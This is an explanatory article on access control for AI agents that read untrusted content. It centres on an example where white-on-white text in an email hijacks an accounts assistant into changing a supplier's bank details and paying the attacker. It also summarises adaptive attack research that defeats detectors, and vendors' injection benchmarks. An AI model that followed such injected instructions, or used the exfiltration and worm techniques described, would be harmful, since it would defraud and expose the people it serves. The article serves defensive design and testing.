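# Least-privilege access control for AI agents that read untrusted content: who is responsible for tool permissions

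## What goes wrong when an agent with tools reads text an attacker wrote?

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, which takes a series of actions towards a goal that a user or an organisation has set. The model only produces text. Some of that text is tool calls, which are structured requests to run a function such as sending an email or scheduling a payment, and ordinary software around the model carries them out. Whether a request succeeds depends on the tool's permissions, including which account it logs in with, which records that account can change and how much money it can move. Access control is the part of computer security that manages these permissions, and its best-known rule, least privilege, is that each program or user should have only the permissions its task needs.

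Least privilege is harder to apply to agents that read email, web pages or documents, because some of that text comes from people who have no authority to instruct the agent. Security engineers call such text untrusted input. A language model may follow an instruction in it as though the user had given it, and the agent then acts with whatever permissions its tools have. Several companies and people usually helped set those permissions, so when money goes missing, it is often unclear which of them should have prevented the loss.

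### An email to the accounts department

Suppose a firm's accounts department runs an assistant built on a language model. The assistant reads a shared inbox, looks up supplier records, replies to emails and schedules payments. Each morning, a clerk asks it to go through the new supplier emails, answer the queries and schedule any payments that are due.

An attacker emails the firm, posing as a packaging supplier it really uses. A clerk who opened the message would see only a polite question about an unpaid invoice. The message also contains a paragraph for whatever AI system handles the mail, written below the question in white type on a white background. This paragraph gives a new bank account for the supplier and asks the system to update the record and pay the invoice today.

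1. The software around the model assembles a prompt out of the firm's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the clerk's request. The model responds with a tool call that fetches the new mail.
2. The mail connector logs in with its own credential and returns the messages as plain text. The white paragraph comes along with the rest, since plain text has no colour.
3. The software adds the messages to the prompt. The firm's words, the clerk's words and the attacker's words now sit in one long sequence.
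4. The model produces a tool call that changes the bank details in the supplier's record. The assistant's job only requires looking records up, but the database connector came with a single credential for reading and writing, and nobody narrowed it. The database checks the credential, which is valid, and saves the new account number.
5. The model produces a tool call that pays the invoice. The invoice is genuine and the amount is right. The payment tool takes the account number from the supplier's record, as its makers intended, and the money goes to the attacker.
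6. The assistant answers the email and reports to the clerk that it has dealt with the morning's post.

The trouble arose because a stranger's text could steer a program that had the authority to edit records and move money. Nobody stole a password or broke into a server, and no single component malfunctioned in the ordinary sense. The assistant could not have paid anyone if it had only been able to read mail, and a payment tool that never received outside text would have been hard for a stranger to reach. The programmer Simon Willison wrote about chatbot plug-ins on his weblog, and he worried most about the fast-growing number of ways people could combine them.

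Five parties had some control over the outcome.

| Party | Who it is here | What it controls |
|---|---|---|
| Model vendor | The company that trained the language model | How strongly the model favours its user's instructions over text it retrieves |
| Deployer | The firm, which connected the model to its inbox, records and payments | Which tools and credentials the assistant has, what limits apply, which actions need approval |
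| Tool provider | The makers of the mail, database and payment connectors | Which functions exist, which arguments they accept, whether a customer can grant reading without writing |
| Data supplier | The real packaging supplier, every other correspondent, and the attacker | What the text contains and, for a database or website, who can write to it |
| User | The clerk | What she asks for, and what she approves when the assistant is set up to ask her |

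One company can hold two of these roles. A model vendor that sells a finished email assistant is also a deployer, because it chose the tools. A software company that sells both the mailbox and the assistant that reads it is both deployer and tool provider. The data supplier's row is unusual because it includes both an honest business and the criminal who impersonates it. The firm may have a contract with the business but can expect nothing from the criminal.

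Three parties contributed to step 4 alone. The tool provider shipped one credential for two kinds of access, the deployer accepted it unchanged, and the vendor's model followed the instructions in the paragraph. If any one of them had acted differently, the account number in the record would not have changed.

### Indirect prompt injection

In an indirect prompt injection, instructions hidden in content that the agent retrieves change what the agent does. Willison credits the term to Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), who introduced it in *Not what you've signed up for*. Earlier work on prompt injection had assumed that the attacker was the user, trying to talk a chatbot out of its content rules or into revealing its standing instructions. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that the attacker needs no access to the system and only has to put the text where the system is likely to fetch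 it.

Greshake and colleagues tried this attack on Bing Chat, code-completion engines and test applications they built on GPT-4. Bing Chat then ran in a sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser and could read the page the user had open. Text on the page affected the model even when it was invisible to visitors. A planted web page works only if someone visits it. Email suits an attacker better because the sender chooses both the target and the moment. Greshake and colleagues listed personal assistants and AI-equipped email clients among the systems that such messages could reach.

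Scanning incoming mail covers only one of the routes by which injected text can reach the accounts assistant. The text could also be in an image, in a file the assistant retrieves, on the supplier's website, or in a passage the clerk herself copies into her request. It can be very short, serving only to make the model fetch a longer text from another address.

The attacker also doesn't need to know much about the firm. Greshake and colleagues observed that an attacker might only have to state a goal, and the model could work out the steps. In the accounts case, the hidden paragraph would not have to name the database connector or the payment tool, because the firm's own software already gives the model descriptions of both. They based this observation on qualitative trials with models from early 2023, and expected later systems to have more autonomy, which would make the attack easier still.

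An attacker can also use injected text for more than payment fraud. If an assistant can search a mailbox and send replies, the attacker can make it send the mailbox's contents to a stranger. The attacker can also make it include the injected text in its replies, so that the text spreads to other people's assistants like a computer worm. Making the assistant give the clerk a false summary of an email requires no permission beyond reading.

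### Why the cure for SQL injection does not carry over

An engineer new to this problem is likely to propose marking the firm's words as instructions and the email as data, and making sure that the machine never executes data. Databases had a similar problem. Many of them take queries in a language called SQL, and in an SQL injection attack somebody types a fragment of SQL into a form on a website. A carelessly written program pastes the fragment into its own query, and the database runs the whole as one command. Parameterised queries prevent this wherever programmers use them. The program sends the database a query with a gap in it and sends the typed text separately to fill the gap, so the database treats the text as a value to look for, whatever it contains.

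David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), argued in December 2025 that language models have no equivalent of the parameterised query. He wrote *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* because experienced web-security professionals kept assuming that the two problems were alike. In both, data can end up working as an instruction. In one of the article's examples, a candidate hides a line in a CV telling a recruiter's scoring model to approve it for interview. But a database engine handles commands and values separately, and a parameterised query uses that separation. A language model takes in one sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next one. Developers can train the model to give some passages priority, mark the outside text as data, or run a detector over it first, but David C objects that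 all of these impose a distinction that the technology itself does not contain.

This argument shows that nothing in the model's construction rules out a successful injection. It doesn't show how often one succeeds against a well-trained model, which has to be measured. The wording is suitably careful: prompt injection may never be "totally mitigated" in the way that SQL injection can be.

Even perfect labels would not remove a further difficulty, which is that people want agents to adjust their actions to what they read. Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) make this observation in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*. In their example, an agent asked to summarise a software issue finds that it depends on a second issue and summarises both. The accounts assistant has to make similar adjustments all day. If the real packaging supplier writes that invoice 212 replaces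 invoice 209, the assistant should pay 212. An assistant that let no email alter its actions would be useless, whereas a database never needs a customer's surname to alter the query. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish an attack from a useful adjustment by where the text came from and how large a change it causes, but current agents have difficulty establishing where text came from.

David C's second reason to worry is the history of SQL injection. People described the attack in the 1990s, but it peaked around 2010, by which time many websites relied on databases and their owners had done little to protect them. Better defaults came after a decade of break-ins. Companies are now building language models into most kinds of software, and prompt injection may have no complete fix. David C advises treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy" rather than thinking of prompt injection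 as a form of code injection.

### Hardy's compiler

Hardy's 1988 article *The Confused Deputy* introduced the term with a "nearly true" story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Tymshare offered its customers a compiler, a program that turns source code into something the machine can run, and customers could name a file for its debugging output. The compiler also recorded statistics on how people used the language in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare's staff gave it permission to write to any file there. That directory also held the company's billing records. A customer named the billing file as the place for his debugging output. He had no permission to write to that file, but the operating system checked only the compiler's permissions, so the output overwrote Tymshare's billing information.

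Hardy then asks who is to blame, and his answer is directly relevant to agents. He considers the checks the compiler might have made and finds a problem with each. It couldn't refuse to write outside the customer's directory, because customers had good reasons to ask for that. It couldn't refuse to write to the system directory, because that directory's name didn't exist when the programmer wrote the code, and some people had legitimate access to it. A special rule for the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed, and somebody would have had to extend it for each new one. Hardy concludes that the code was correct when it was written and became wrong when somebody added the licence. To notice this, that person would have had to examine every situation in which the compiler wrote a file.

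The accounts assistant closely fits this pattern. The connector that could write to supplier records was harmless while only the firm's own staff used it. It became dangerous when the firm attached it to a program that reads strangers' mail. By Hardy's reasoning, we should look for the mistake in the deployer's decision to grant that permission.

Security researchers call the underlying condition ambient authority. A program has ambient authority when it only has to specify an object and an operation, and the system decides whether to allow the request based on which program made it. The call in step 4 specifies a supplier and an account number, and the database recognises the assistant's credential. The call doesn't record whether the clerk or a stranger prompted it. Tymshare first tried to fix this by adding a system function that let the compiler "switch hats" and declare which of its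 two authorities it was using. Some applications soon needed more than two, and an assistant that deals with a clerk, her manager and every correspondent in a shared inbox would need a great many.

Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, which Saltzer and Schroeder define in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) as "an unforgeable ticket". Presenting the ticket proves a right of access to the object it names. Under that scheme, the compiler would hold a ticket for the statistics file, and the customer would supply one for the output file. The customer has no ticket for the billing records, so typing that file's name would not give the compiler access to it. In the accounts department, the clerk's approval of an invoice could produce a ticket to pay that invoice, up to its amount, into the account already on file. Naming an account in the attacker's email would not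 authorize a payment to it.

The programmer of Hardy's compiler knew at every line which of the two authorities the program should be using, and lacked only a way to tell the operating system. But a language model has no lines of code where a programmer has made that choice. If it holds one ticket to pay a supplier and another to edit that supplier's record, it may use the second because of an instruction in an email. On this view, the language model has no cure, unlike the classical confused deputy, which is how to understand David C's word "inherently". Capabilities still help, mostly because the model can't misuse tickets it never receives.

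### Which permissions, and who checks them

Saltzer and Schroeder set out their design principles in the opening part of the same paper, and three of them apply directly to deciding which tickets the accounts assistant should get.

Least privilege means that every program and user works with the smallest set of privileges needed to complete the job. Saltzer and Schroeder valued it mainly for limiting the damage from accidents and errors, but it limits the damage from an attacker just as well. The assistant needs only to look up supplier records, so it should have read-only access to them. Step 4 then fails, and in step 5 the money goes to the genuine supplier, though perhaps earlier than the firm intended. The principle helps less with the payment tool, which the firm can't remove because scheduling payments is part of the assistant's job. The firm can only restrict the tool, for instance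 to certain payees or sums.

The second principle, fail-safe defaults, is that the system refuses access unless a rule permits it. A payment tool built this way pays only accounts that a person has approved, so it rejects even those nobody thought to forbid. Saltzer and Schroeder reasoned that mistakes in such a design come to light quickly. If the firm forgets to approve a real supplier, the supplier will complain about not being paid. A firm that instead relies on a list of forbidden accounts won't notice a missing one until a payment to it appears on the bank statement. Filters that look for known attack phrases in incoming text have a related weakness, David C points out, because an attacker can rephrase an attack in infinitely many ways.

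Complete mediation requires a check on every access to every object. For an agent, this means checking each tool call, even late in a chain that began innocently. A valid login at the start of the day is not enough. The database in step 4 checked only the credential. Where the check sits also matters a good deal. Christodorescu and colleagues note that some agents work by clicking and typing in a browser, and a rule about clicks is close to meaningless because one click may pay an invoice and another may open a help page. If an assistant instead calls a payment function with a named payee and an amount, the check can test both against a rule.

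The idea of a separate component that does the checking is older still, and appears in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972), a report to the US Air Force, which wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. Anderson's panel worried about the malicious user, someone with legitimate access who could run their own programs. The sender of the hidden paragraph has no account at the firm, but if feeding retrieved text to a model resembles running arbitrary code, as Greshake and colleagues argue, the email puts its sender in much the same position as that user.

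Anderson proposed a reference monitor, which checks each attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program against a table of what that program's user is allowed to do. It blocks anything the table doesn't permit. He set three requirements for it, and each has a counterpart in the accounts department.

The payment check has to be tamper-proof. Suppose the firm's rule is to pay only into the account on the supplier's record. If the assistant can edit that record, it can change which account the rule allows. This happened between steps 4 and 5, and the payment check then worked as designed on an account number the attacker had supplied.

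The system also has to run the check every time the agent acts. A careful check on the payment tool does little good if the same agent can make payments through a browser that is logged in to the firm's online bank.

And it has to be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. Anderson faulted a Honeywell operating system of the day on this ground, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many to examine. A large language model consists of billions of numerical weights that no one can read as rules, which disqualifies it from being its own monitor. Christodorescu and colleagues make the same objection in terms of probability: a monitor that correctly refuses 99% of the time leaves an attacker the remaining 1%. Nor can testing close the gap. Anderson had little faith in the "tiger teams" that organisations hired to break into their computers, since a team that failed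 would have shown only that the state of the system's security was unknown. (None of the teams he knew of had failed.)

The monitor therefore has to be a separate, simple program between the model and the tools that checks each tool call against a written policy. A policy that only listed who may use which tools would not have stopped the fraud, because Anderson wanted to limit each program to what its user was entitled to do, and the clerk is entitled to pay suppliers. The policy also has to cover details such as which account the money is going to and who last changed the account number. Such conditions were familiar in 1975. *Basic Principles of Information Protection*, the part of Saltzer and Schroeder's paper that contains the design principles, opens with the example of an airline reservation agent who might have authority to cancel bookings for people whose names he can supply.

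### Fooling the model less often, and losing less when it happens

The firm can reduce the chance that a given email gets the model to do what the attacker wants, or limit how much the attacker gains when that happens. David C similarly concludes that the most anyone can hope for is to reduce the likelihood or the impact of these attacks.

It is mostly the model vendor that can lower the chance of an attack succeeding, by training the model to disregard instructions in retrieved text. The deployer can lower it further by marking outside text as data and by filtering. But even if each email is unlikely to succeed, an attacker who sends many has a much better chance. Using the 99% from above purely as an illustration, if an attacker sends a hundred emails with independent results, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. An attacker who learns from the failures will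 do better.

The second quantity depends mostly on the deployer and the tool providers. For an agent with tools, David C defines the impact of an injection as the worst that could happen if the attacker had direct access to those tools. The firm can assess this without knowing anything about language models by asking what a thief could do with the assistant's logins. With the permissions in the example, a thief could redirect any supplier's payments. With read-only records and a list of approved accounts, the thief could pay real suppliers at the wrong time, which is a nuisance, and could still read the mail and send replies, which may be worse. David C therefore wants designers to put more effort into deterministic safeguards (ordinary code that gives the same answer every time), and adds a rule of thumb for lowering an agent's privileges while it handles outsiders' text.

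A better-trained model makes all the harms less likely, including those nobody listed, but there is no guarantee that it will resist the next malicious email. Removing a permission blocks an action however persuasive the email is, but only if the action goes through a tool. It doesn't prevent a false summary. An assistant with no write access and no payment tool can still report that the packaging supplier has changed banks and that the new details check out, and the clerk, who has every permission she needs, may then make the change.

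Some risk remains after both. David C writes that if a system's security cannot tolerate that risk, it may not be a good use for a language model. An accounts department that reached this conclusion could keep the assistant for drafting replies and have the clerk schedule the payments.

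## How far can a model be relied on to ignore injected instructions?

Whether the accounts department has to stop its assistant from making payments depends partly on how often the model would follow the hidden paragraph. Model vendors publish figures on this, and some are now very low. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that single injection attempts against its Claude Opus 5 model succeeded 0.2% of the time on one benchmark. Before the firm relies on a number like that, it needs to know who attacked the model, how many tries they had, and how closely the test resembles its own inbox.

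### Training, marking and detecting

The vendor's most direct control is training. An instruction hierarchy ranks the sources of text in a prompt, usually with the developer's standing instructions first, the user's requests next and tool results last. The vendor trains the model on conflicts between these sources, rewarding it for following the higher-ranked one. The hidden paragraph came in through the mail connector, so the model should treat it as part of the email's content, like the invoice number. However, training gives the model only a tendency to follow the ranking. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites tests of an instruction hierarchy on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, in which known attacks scored 0.68 and 0.75 on a scale where 1 means that every attack works.

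In adversarial training, the vendor generates attacks and trains the model to finish the user's task in spite of them. OpenAI does this with an automated attacker called GPT-Red, which it trained through self-play, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives the aim as stronger resistance to malicious instructions while the model stays able to do legitimate work. (A system card is a vendor's report on how it tested a model.)

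The software around the model can also use spotlighting, which puts special markers around some passages or transforms the outside text to make its origin obvious to the model. Microsoft combines spotlighting with a detector called Prompt Shields, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*. A simpler technique, prompt sandwiching, repeats the clerk's request after the emails to keep the model on that task.

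Classifiers are separate models that look for attacks. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), a brief from an industry body of AI developers, mentions classifiers on inputs, outputs and activations, which are the numbers inside the main model as it processes text. In some of its products, Anthropic uses probes that flag malicious tool results and a classifier that blocks dangerous tool calls. This classifier checks tool calls at the point where a reference monitor would, but it estimates whether a call is dangerous, whereas a monitor applies a written rule.

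Only the vendor can train a proprietary model, but a deployer can mark untrusted content and add detection of injected instructions itself, and it may have to. Anthropic's strongest safeguards, for example, come with its own browser products, so a firm that builds an assistant on the bare model should not assume it has them.

### Fixed tests and attackers who adapt

AgentDojo, a benchmark that Debenedetti and colleagues published in 2024, is a typical test of such defences. An agent works in a simulated office with email, chat, travel booking and a bank account. The benchmark has 97 ordinary tasks and 629 security cases. Each security case pairs an ordinary task with an attacker's goal and includes the attacker's text in the data that the agent will read. Because an agent could resist every attack by doing nothing, researchers report both the attack success rate (the share of attempts that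 achieve the attacker's goal) and utility (the share of ordinary tasks the agent still completes).

Tests that reuse a fixed set of attacks are weak because those attacks were written before the defence existed, whereas a criminal can study the defence first. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, measured how much difference this makes in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025). They attacked twelve published defences and broke most of them more than 90% of the time, although most had originally been reported to have attack success rates near zero.

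Their automated attacks all worked in a loop. The attacker proposed a text, tried it on the defended system, scored the result and used the score to write a better one. Depending on the defence, the attacker was a language model that learned from its scores, a search program that generated variations of the most promising texts, or a method that used the defended model's internal gradients. More than 500 people also took part in an online competition to break the defences by hand. For each defence the researchers chose the attack they thought most likely to work, and checked the successes manually.

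Spotlighting and prompt sandwiching let through as few as 1% of AgentDojo's own attacks, but more than 95% of the adaptive ones. For MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injection, the rate rose from 2% to 96%. Three of the four detectors failed more than 90% of the time, and the fourth, PIGuard, failed 71% of the time. Many of the texts that got past the detectors read like routine office notices, with no obvious attempt to override the user. A detector strict enough to stop them would also stop a lot of genuine mail, such as the real supplier's message that invoice 212 replaces invoice 209.

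The defence MELON relies on attackers not knowing how it works. It runs the agent a second time with a dummy request in place of the user's, and if the agent makes the same tool calls, MELON treats them as caused by the outside text. The search program got past MELON 76% of the time when the attacker didn't know the defence's design, and 95% of the time when the attacker did.

For these results, Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with ample computing power. Their search attack on the detectors also received the detector's confidence score after each try, which a stranger emailing the accounts department would not get. They warn that the rates aren't comparable between defences, because the benchmarks differ. Two of the twelve defences mainly target jailbreaks, where the attacker is the user, and none is a classifier on activations. The closest evidence on such classifiers is a result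 that Narisetty and colleagues cite for Attention Tracker, a detector that monitors the model's internal attention patterns. It separated attacks from harmless text perfectly on standard benchmarks, but missed 69% of attacks on another benchmark and all of them after a trivial adaptation.

Even with these caveats, a score near zero on a fixed set of attacks gave almost no indication of how a defence would do against an attacker who adapted. Automated attackers can also be too weak. On a selected subset of cases, the search program succeeded 69% of the time, while the human competitors, taken together, succeeded every time.

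The same paper describes an encouraging precedent from image recognition, where training against a fixed collection of attacks failed, but training against attacks that kept improving alongside the model made it meaningfully robust. OpenAI's work with GPT-Red resembles the second approach, so the twelve failures aren't enough to tell how well 2026 models should resist injected instructions.

### One attempt, ten, a hundred

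The most frequently quoted figures for repeated attempts are for Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in late 2025. According to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, an attacker using strong attacks succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten, and 63.0% with a hundred.

The Decoder attributes the quoted figures to a benchmark from Gray Swan, a security company that collects attacks through public competitions. Anthropic's system card for the model charts Gray Swan's results in two versions, one for indirect injection alone and one that adds direct attacks and jailbreaks. Attacks succeeded more often in the second version, so the quoted figures may include attacks that no email could deliver. Narisetty and colleagues attribute the figures to a test of coding agents instead, but Anthropic's results for that test are much lower, at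 0.3% after one attempt and 10.0% after two hundred, with extended thinking (a setting in which the model reasons at length before it acts).

The earlier calculation for a hundred emails assumed that attempts are independent. If each attempt has a 4.7% chance of success, the chance of at least one success is 38% in ten attempts and 99% in a hundred. The reported rate is close to this for ten attempts, at 33.6%, but far below it for a hundred, at 63.0%.

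The most likely reason is that 4.7% is an average over scenarios that differ a lot. As an illustration, if each attempt succeeded 7.5% of the time in 63% of the scenarios and never in the rest, the averages would be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, which almost exactly matches the report. Repeated attempts help the attacker only in scenarios where the model is vulnerable. Successes were clustered in this way in Anthropic's later computer-use test of Opus 5, where about 15 of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios.

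The gap shows that multiplying out a single-attempt rate can badly overstate an attacker's chances. It doesn't show that the model noticed the repetition and became more careful, or that the remaining 37% of scenarios are safe. Other mixtures of scenarios also fit the three numbers, and in some of them the rate keeps rising after the hundredth attempt. Narisetty and colleagues describe the failure probability as climbing towards certainty, but three points can't support that claim. A firm whose own set-up is one of the weak scenarios also faces a higher risk than the average. Gray Swan drew its attacks from an existing pool, and Anthropic expected determined attackers with time to work on specific weaknesses to do better.

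### The figures for 2026

By July 2026, attack success rates were much lower. On Gray Swan's newer benchmark for indirect prompt injection, the chance that an attacker succeeded within 15 attempts was 2.0% for Opus 5, compared with 5.5% for its predecessor, Opus 4.8. It was 16.5% for Muse Spark, the best model from another company, and 20.0% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and reported 8.5% within 15 attempts, compared with 27.0% for Sol. Sol's two scores differ because the vendors used different selections of attacks. OpenAI's 1,810 attacks came from Gray Swan's competitions in the first and second quarters of the year, and Anthropic's came from the first quarter only. Opus 5's 2.0% and Astra's 8.5% are therefore not directly comparable either. Gray Swan is a separate company, so its results are more independent than a vendor's own, although the vendors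 published these results in their system cards.

The attack success rate is lower still on OpenAI's internal test of indirect injection, where Astra resisted 99.79% of attacks, up from 96.23% for Sol. But those attacks come from GPT-Red, the same kind of attacker that OpenAI uses in training, so the model had trained against similar attacks. This concern is worth taking seriously because the three variants of GPT-5.6 rank differently on another benchmark. On OpenAI's test, TechRepublic reports, Luna was the most robust, with an attack success rate of 2.94%, compared with 3.32% for Terra and 3.77% for Sol. On Gray Swan's benchmark, as Anthropic reported it, Luna was the least robust by a wide margin, with an attack success rate of 43.9% within 15 attempts, compared with 30.4% for Terra.

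Anthropic also ran tests that it describes as adaptive, and cites work by Nasr and colleagues as its reason for not relying on fixed attack sets. The results for Opus 5 with extended thinking vary with the kind of work the agent does.

| Agent's work | Attempts per scenario | Attempts that succeeded | Scenarios with at least one success | The same, with Anthropic's safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
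| Coding | 200 | 0.56% | 13 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
| Operating a computer through its screen | 200 | 0.54% | 1 of 14 | 1 of 14 |
| Browsing the web | 10 | 3.70% | 11 of 129 | 0 of 129 |

In the coding row, the success rate depends heavily on whether it is measured per attempt or per scenario. About one attempt in 180 succeeded, but an attacker who kept trying got through in almost a third of the scenarios. Even that may be an underestimate, because Anthropic tuned the coding attacker against earlier models before using it on Opus 5. In the computer test, by contrast, Anthropic tuned the attacker directly on the scenarios it was scoring.

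The zero in the browsing row attracted the most attention. The Decoder's news report *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* treated it as a possible solution to the biggest security flaw in AI agents. Boris Cherny of Anthropic called the model "very hard to prompt inject successfully" in a comment quoted on Simon Willison's Weblog (2026). The result is good, but 129 scenarios can't establish a rate of zero. If 2.3% of scenarios were truly vulnerable, a test of that size would still find no vulnerable scenarios about one time in twenty.

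Opus 4.5, operating a computer with extended thinking, resisted all attacks even after 200 attempts per scenario, and Anthropic announced that it would develop stronger attacks. Its next model, Opus 4.6, went through a similar test in February 2026. VentureBeat reports that, without safeguards, attackers succeeded 17.8% of the time on a single attempt and 78.6% of the time within 200 attempts, and that safeguards lowered the second figure only to 57.1%. The published rates don't show whether the model had got worse or the attacks had got better.

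### How much weight the rates can bear

There is a serious case for relying on the model. Attack success rates are falling fast on tests that stay the same from one model to the next. Between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, which Anthropic released about two months apart, the share of attempts that succeeded fell from 7.03% to 0.56% in coding and from 31.5% to 3.70% in browsing. A resistant model also protects against harms that no permission covers, such as the false summary to the clerk. Anthropic also argues that its adaptive tests favour the attacker, because a real attacker usually doesn't know the target's set-up and can't try 200 times without increasing the risk of detection.

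A persistent attacker's chance of success depends heavily on how often the firm notices failed attempts. Suppose each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and after each failure there is a probability *q* that somebody notices and shuts the attacker out. An attacker who keeps trying until one of these happens succeeds with probability *p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*q*). Take *p* as 0.2%, the single-attempt figure for Opus 5. If the firm notices one failure in ten, the attacker's overall chance is about 2%. If it notices one in a hundred, the chance is about 17%. If it never notices, the attacker eventually succeeds, assuming the firm's set-up has a weakness.

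The value of detection therefore depends on *q*, which the deployer largely controls. In the accounts department, *q* could easily be close to zero. When an injection fails, the assistant simply answers the polite question about the invoice, and the clerk sees nothing unusual because the injected paragraph is white text on a white background. A failed attempt has no consequence for the attacker unless someone logs it, recognises it and acts on it.

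Attackers can also spread their attempts across many targets. If a criminal sends one email to each of 10,000 firms with similar assistants, a success rate of 0.2% yields about 20 victims, and no firm sees more than one attempt. In discussing Opus 4.5, Anthropic pointed out that a single malicious text on a public page can compromise any agent that processes it, so the attacker doesn't need to choose a target. If anyone can buy the agent, the attacker can test attacks on a private copy and send only the ones that work.

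A newer model does not always resist injected instructions better than its predecessor. In the browsing test, 29.7% of attempts succeeded against Mythos 5 without safeguards. The rate for Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line, was 5.9% on what was apparently the same test, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic’s browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged*. But with Anthropic's strongest safeguards on, no attack on Mythos 5 succeeded.

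The vendors don't claim to have solved prompt injection. OpenAI said in December 2025 that it is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", as quoted by Narisetty and colleagues. Anthropic presented its Opus 4.5 results as progress but said the model was not immune. The Frontier Model Forum advised in June 2026 against relying on detection alone and recommended limits outside the model that no text in the prompt can override. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Infosecurity Europe*, Ariel Fogel, a researcher at Pillar Security, told a security conference that year that the problem remained unsolved, and gave much the same reason as David C.

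On this evidence, a firm can reasonably count on a good model to stop most attacks, including nearly all the careless ones. That may be enough for an assistant that drafts replies, but not where one successful attack could redirect a large payment, because a low success rate doesn't limit the size of the loss and the attacker can choose which payment to target.

### What a deployer has to measure itself

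Published figures can help a firm choose a model. If one table compares several models under the same attacks, the ranking is informative for that kind of work. The firm should look for the row closest to its own agent and check whether the vendor's safeguards were on and whether the model's settings match the ones it will use. With extended thinking, Opus 4.8 was more robust in coding (7.03% of attack attempts succeeded, against 17.44% without) and less robust in browsing (31.5% against 17.8%).

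The firm can't assume the vendor's percentage will hold for its own inbox. TechRepublic notes that OpenAI's figures measure success in the vendor's test environments, not the probability of a breach in production. The vendor's test included none of the accounts assistant's standing instructions, connectors or mail. An injection rate also leaves out mistakes that involve no attacker. In a separate OpenAI test with deliberately ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, Astra made unauthorised transactions in 4.3% of cases, even with a policy on when to ask for approval.

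The firm therefore needs to attack a copy of its own agent, using test accounts in place of real ones. The attacks should target what the agent's permissions allow, which here would include changing a supplier's bank details and sending the mailbox's contents to a stranger. Nasr and colleagues recommend giving human testers full details of the defences. The firm should try each scenario many times and record both the share of attempts that succeed and the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeds.

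It should also run ordinary work through the same copy to check whether the assistant still pays invoice 212 when the supplier sends it to replace invoice 209, and how often a detector delays genuine mail. It should count how many failed attacks raise an alert that somebody reads, which gives it a value for *q* that no vendor can supply.

Small tests will not confirm that attacks have a very low success rate. To be 95% confident that fewer than 0.2% of attempts succeed, the firm would need about 1,500 independent attempts with no successes, and variations on one email are not independent. Nasr and colleagues point out that passing a test does not prove a defence secure, as Anderson said of tiger teams in 1972. The result also applies only to the version tested, so the firm would need to run the attacks again whenever it changes the model, adds a connector or edits the standing instructions.

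## Which limits can a deployer enforce outside the model?

Besides testing a copy of the assistant, the firm can limit the damage a successful injection can do. It can choose which tools the assistant has, restrict what each tool call contains, decide whose credentials the call uses, and run the software in a sandbox. These limits would have stopped the supplier fraud at more than one point. They also hinder some legitimate work, and an attacker can still do harm without breaking any of them.

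### Which tools the assistant has

The simplest limit is not to connect a tool. The accounts assistant doesn't need the database connector's function for editing records, so the firm can leave that out. The software also has to reject calls to any function that isn't on the list of allowed functions, because an email could describe a function hidden from the model, and the model could then try to call it.

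Lists of tools tend to grow. Microsoft's guidance on agent identities and permissions describes a team that gives an agent a broad reading role because the first use looks harmless. The team later wants the agent to fix the problems it finds, and gives it more access than it needs instead of redesigning the role. Microsoft recommends roles built around small tasks, with separate roles for reading and writing, and extra privileges that expire when the work is done. When the clerk only wants queries answered, the software could leave out the payment tool.

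A firm can also limit what a tool returns. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists this as one of the levels where least privilege has to apply. If the supplier lookup returns only the last four digits of an account number, the assistant can still answer most queries, and an attacker can't make it reveal the rest.

None of this helps with the payment tool, which the assistant needs. *ToolFence* (2026) calls an attack "within-tool hijacking" when a permitted tool receives an argument the attacker chose, such as a bank account number. To stop these attacks, the firm needs rules about the contents of each call.

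### What each call may contain

The firm could write a policy like this one:

1. The assistant may read the accounts inbox and look up suppliers, purchase orders and invoices.
2. It may schedule a payment only for an unpaid invoice with a matching purchase order, only to the account on that supplier's record, and only up to the amount still open on the order.
3. No payment leaves before the invoice is due.
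4. The clerk must approve any payment above £5,000, and any payment to an account number that somebody changed in the past 30 days.
5. The assistant may send replies only to the email address on the supplier's record, without attachments.
6. The software refuses every other call and shows the clerk which messages the assistant had just read.

A small program between the model and the connectors enforces these rules. It gets the account number and order amount from the firm's database instead of relying on the model for them. The program greatly limits what the malicious email from the supposed packaging supplier can do.

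| What the assistant tries after reading the email | What the program does |
|---|---|
| Change the bank details on the supplier's record | Refuses, since no rule allows it, and alerts the clerk |
| Pay the invoice straight into the attacker's account | Refuses, because the account isn't the one on the record |
| Pay the invoice today | Holds the payment until the due date, when the money goes to the real supplier |
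| Email the inbox's contents to the attacker | Refuses, unless the attacker controls the address on the supplier's record |
| Tell the clerk that the supplier has changed banks | Nothing, because this is text and not a tool call |

The alert may be worth as much as the refusal, because failed injections would otherwise go unnoticed. An injection that persuades the model now produces a forbidden call, and somebody hears about it. (An email that the model simply ignores still leaves no trace.)

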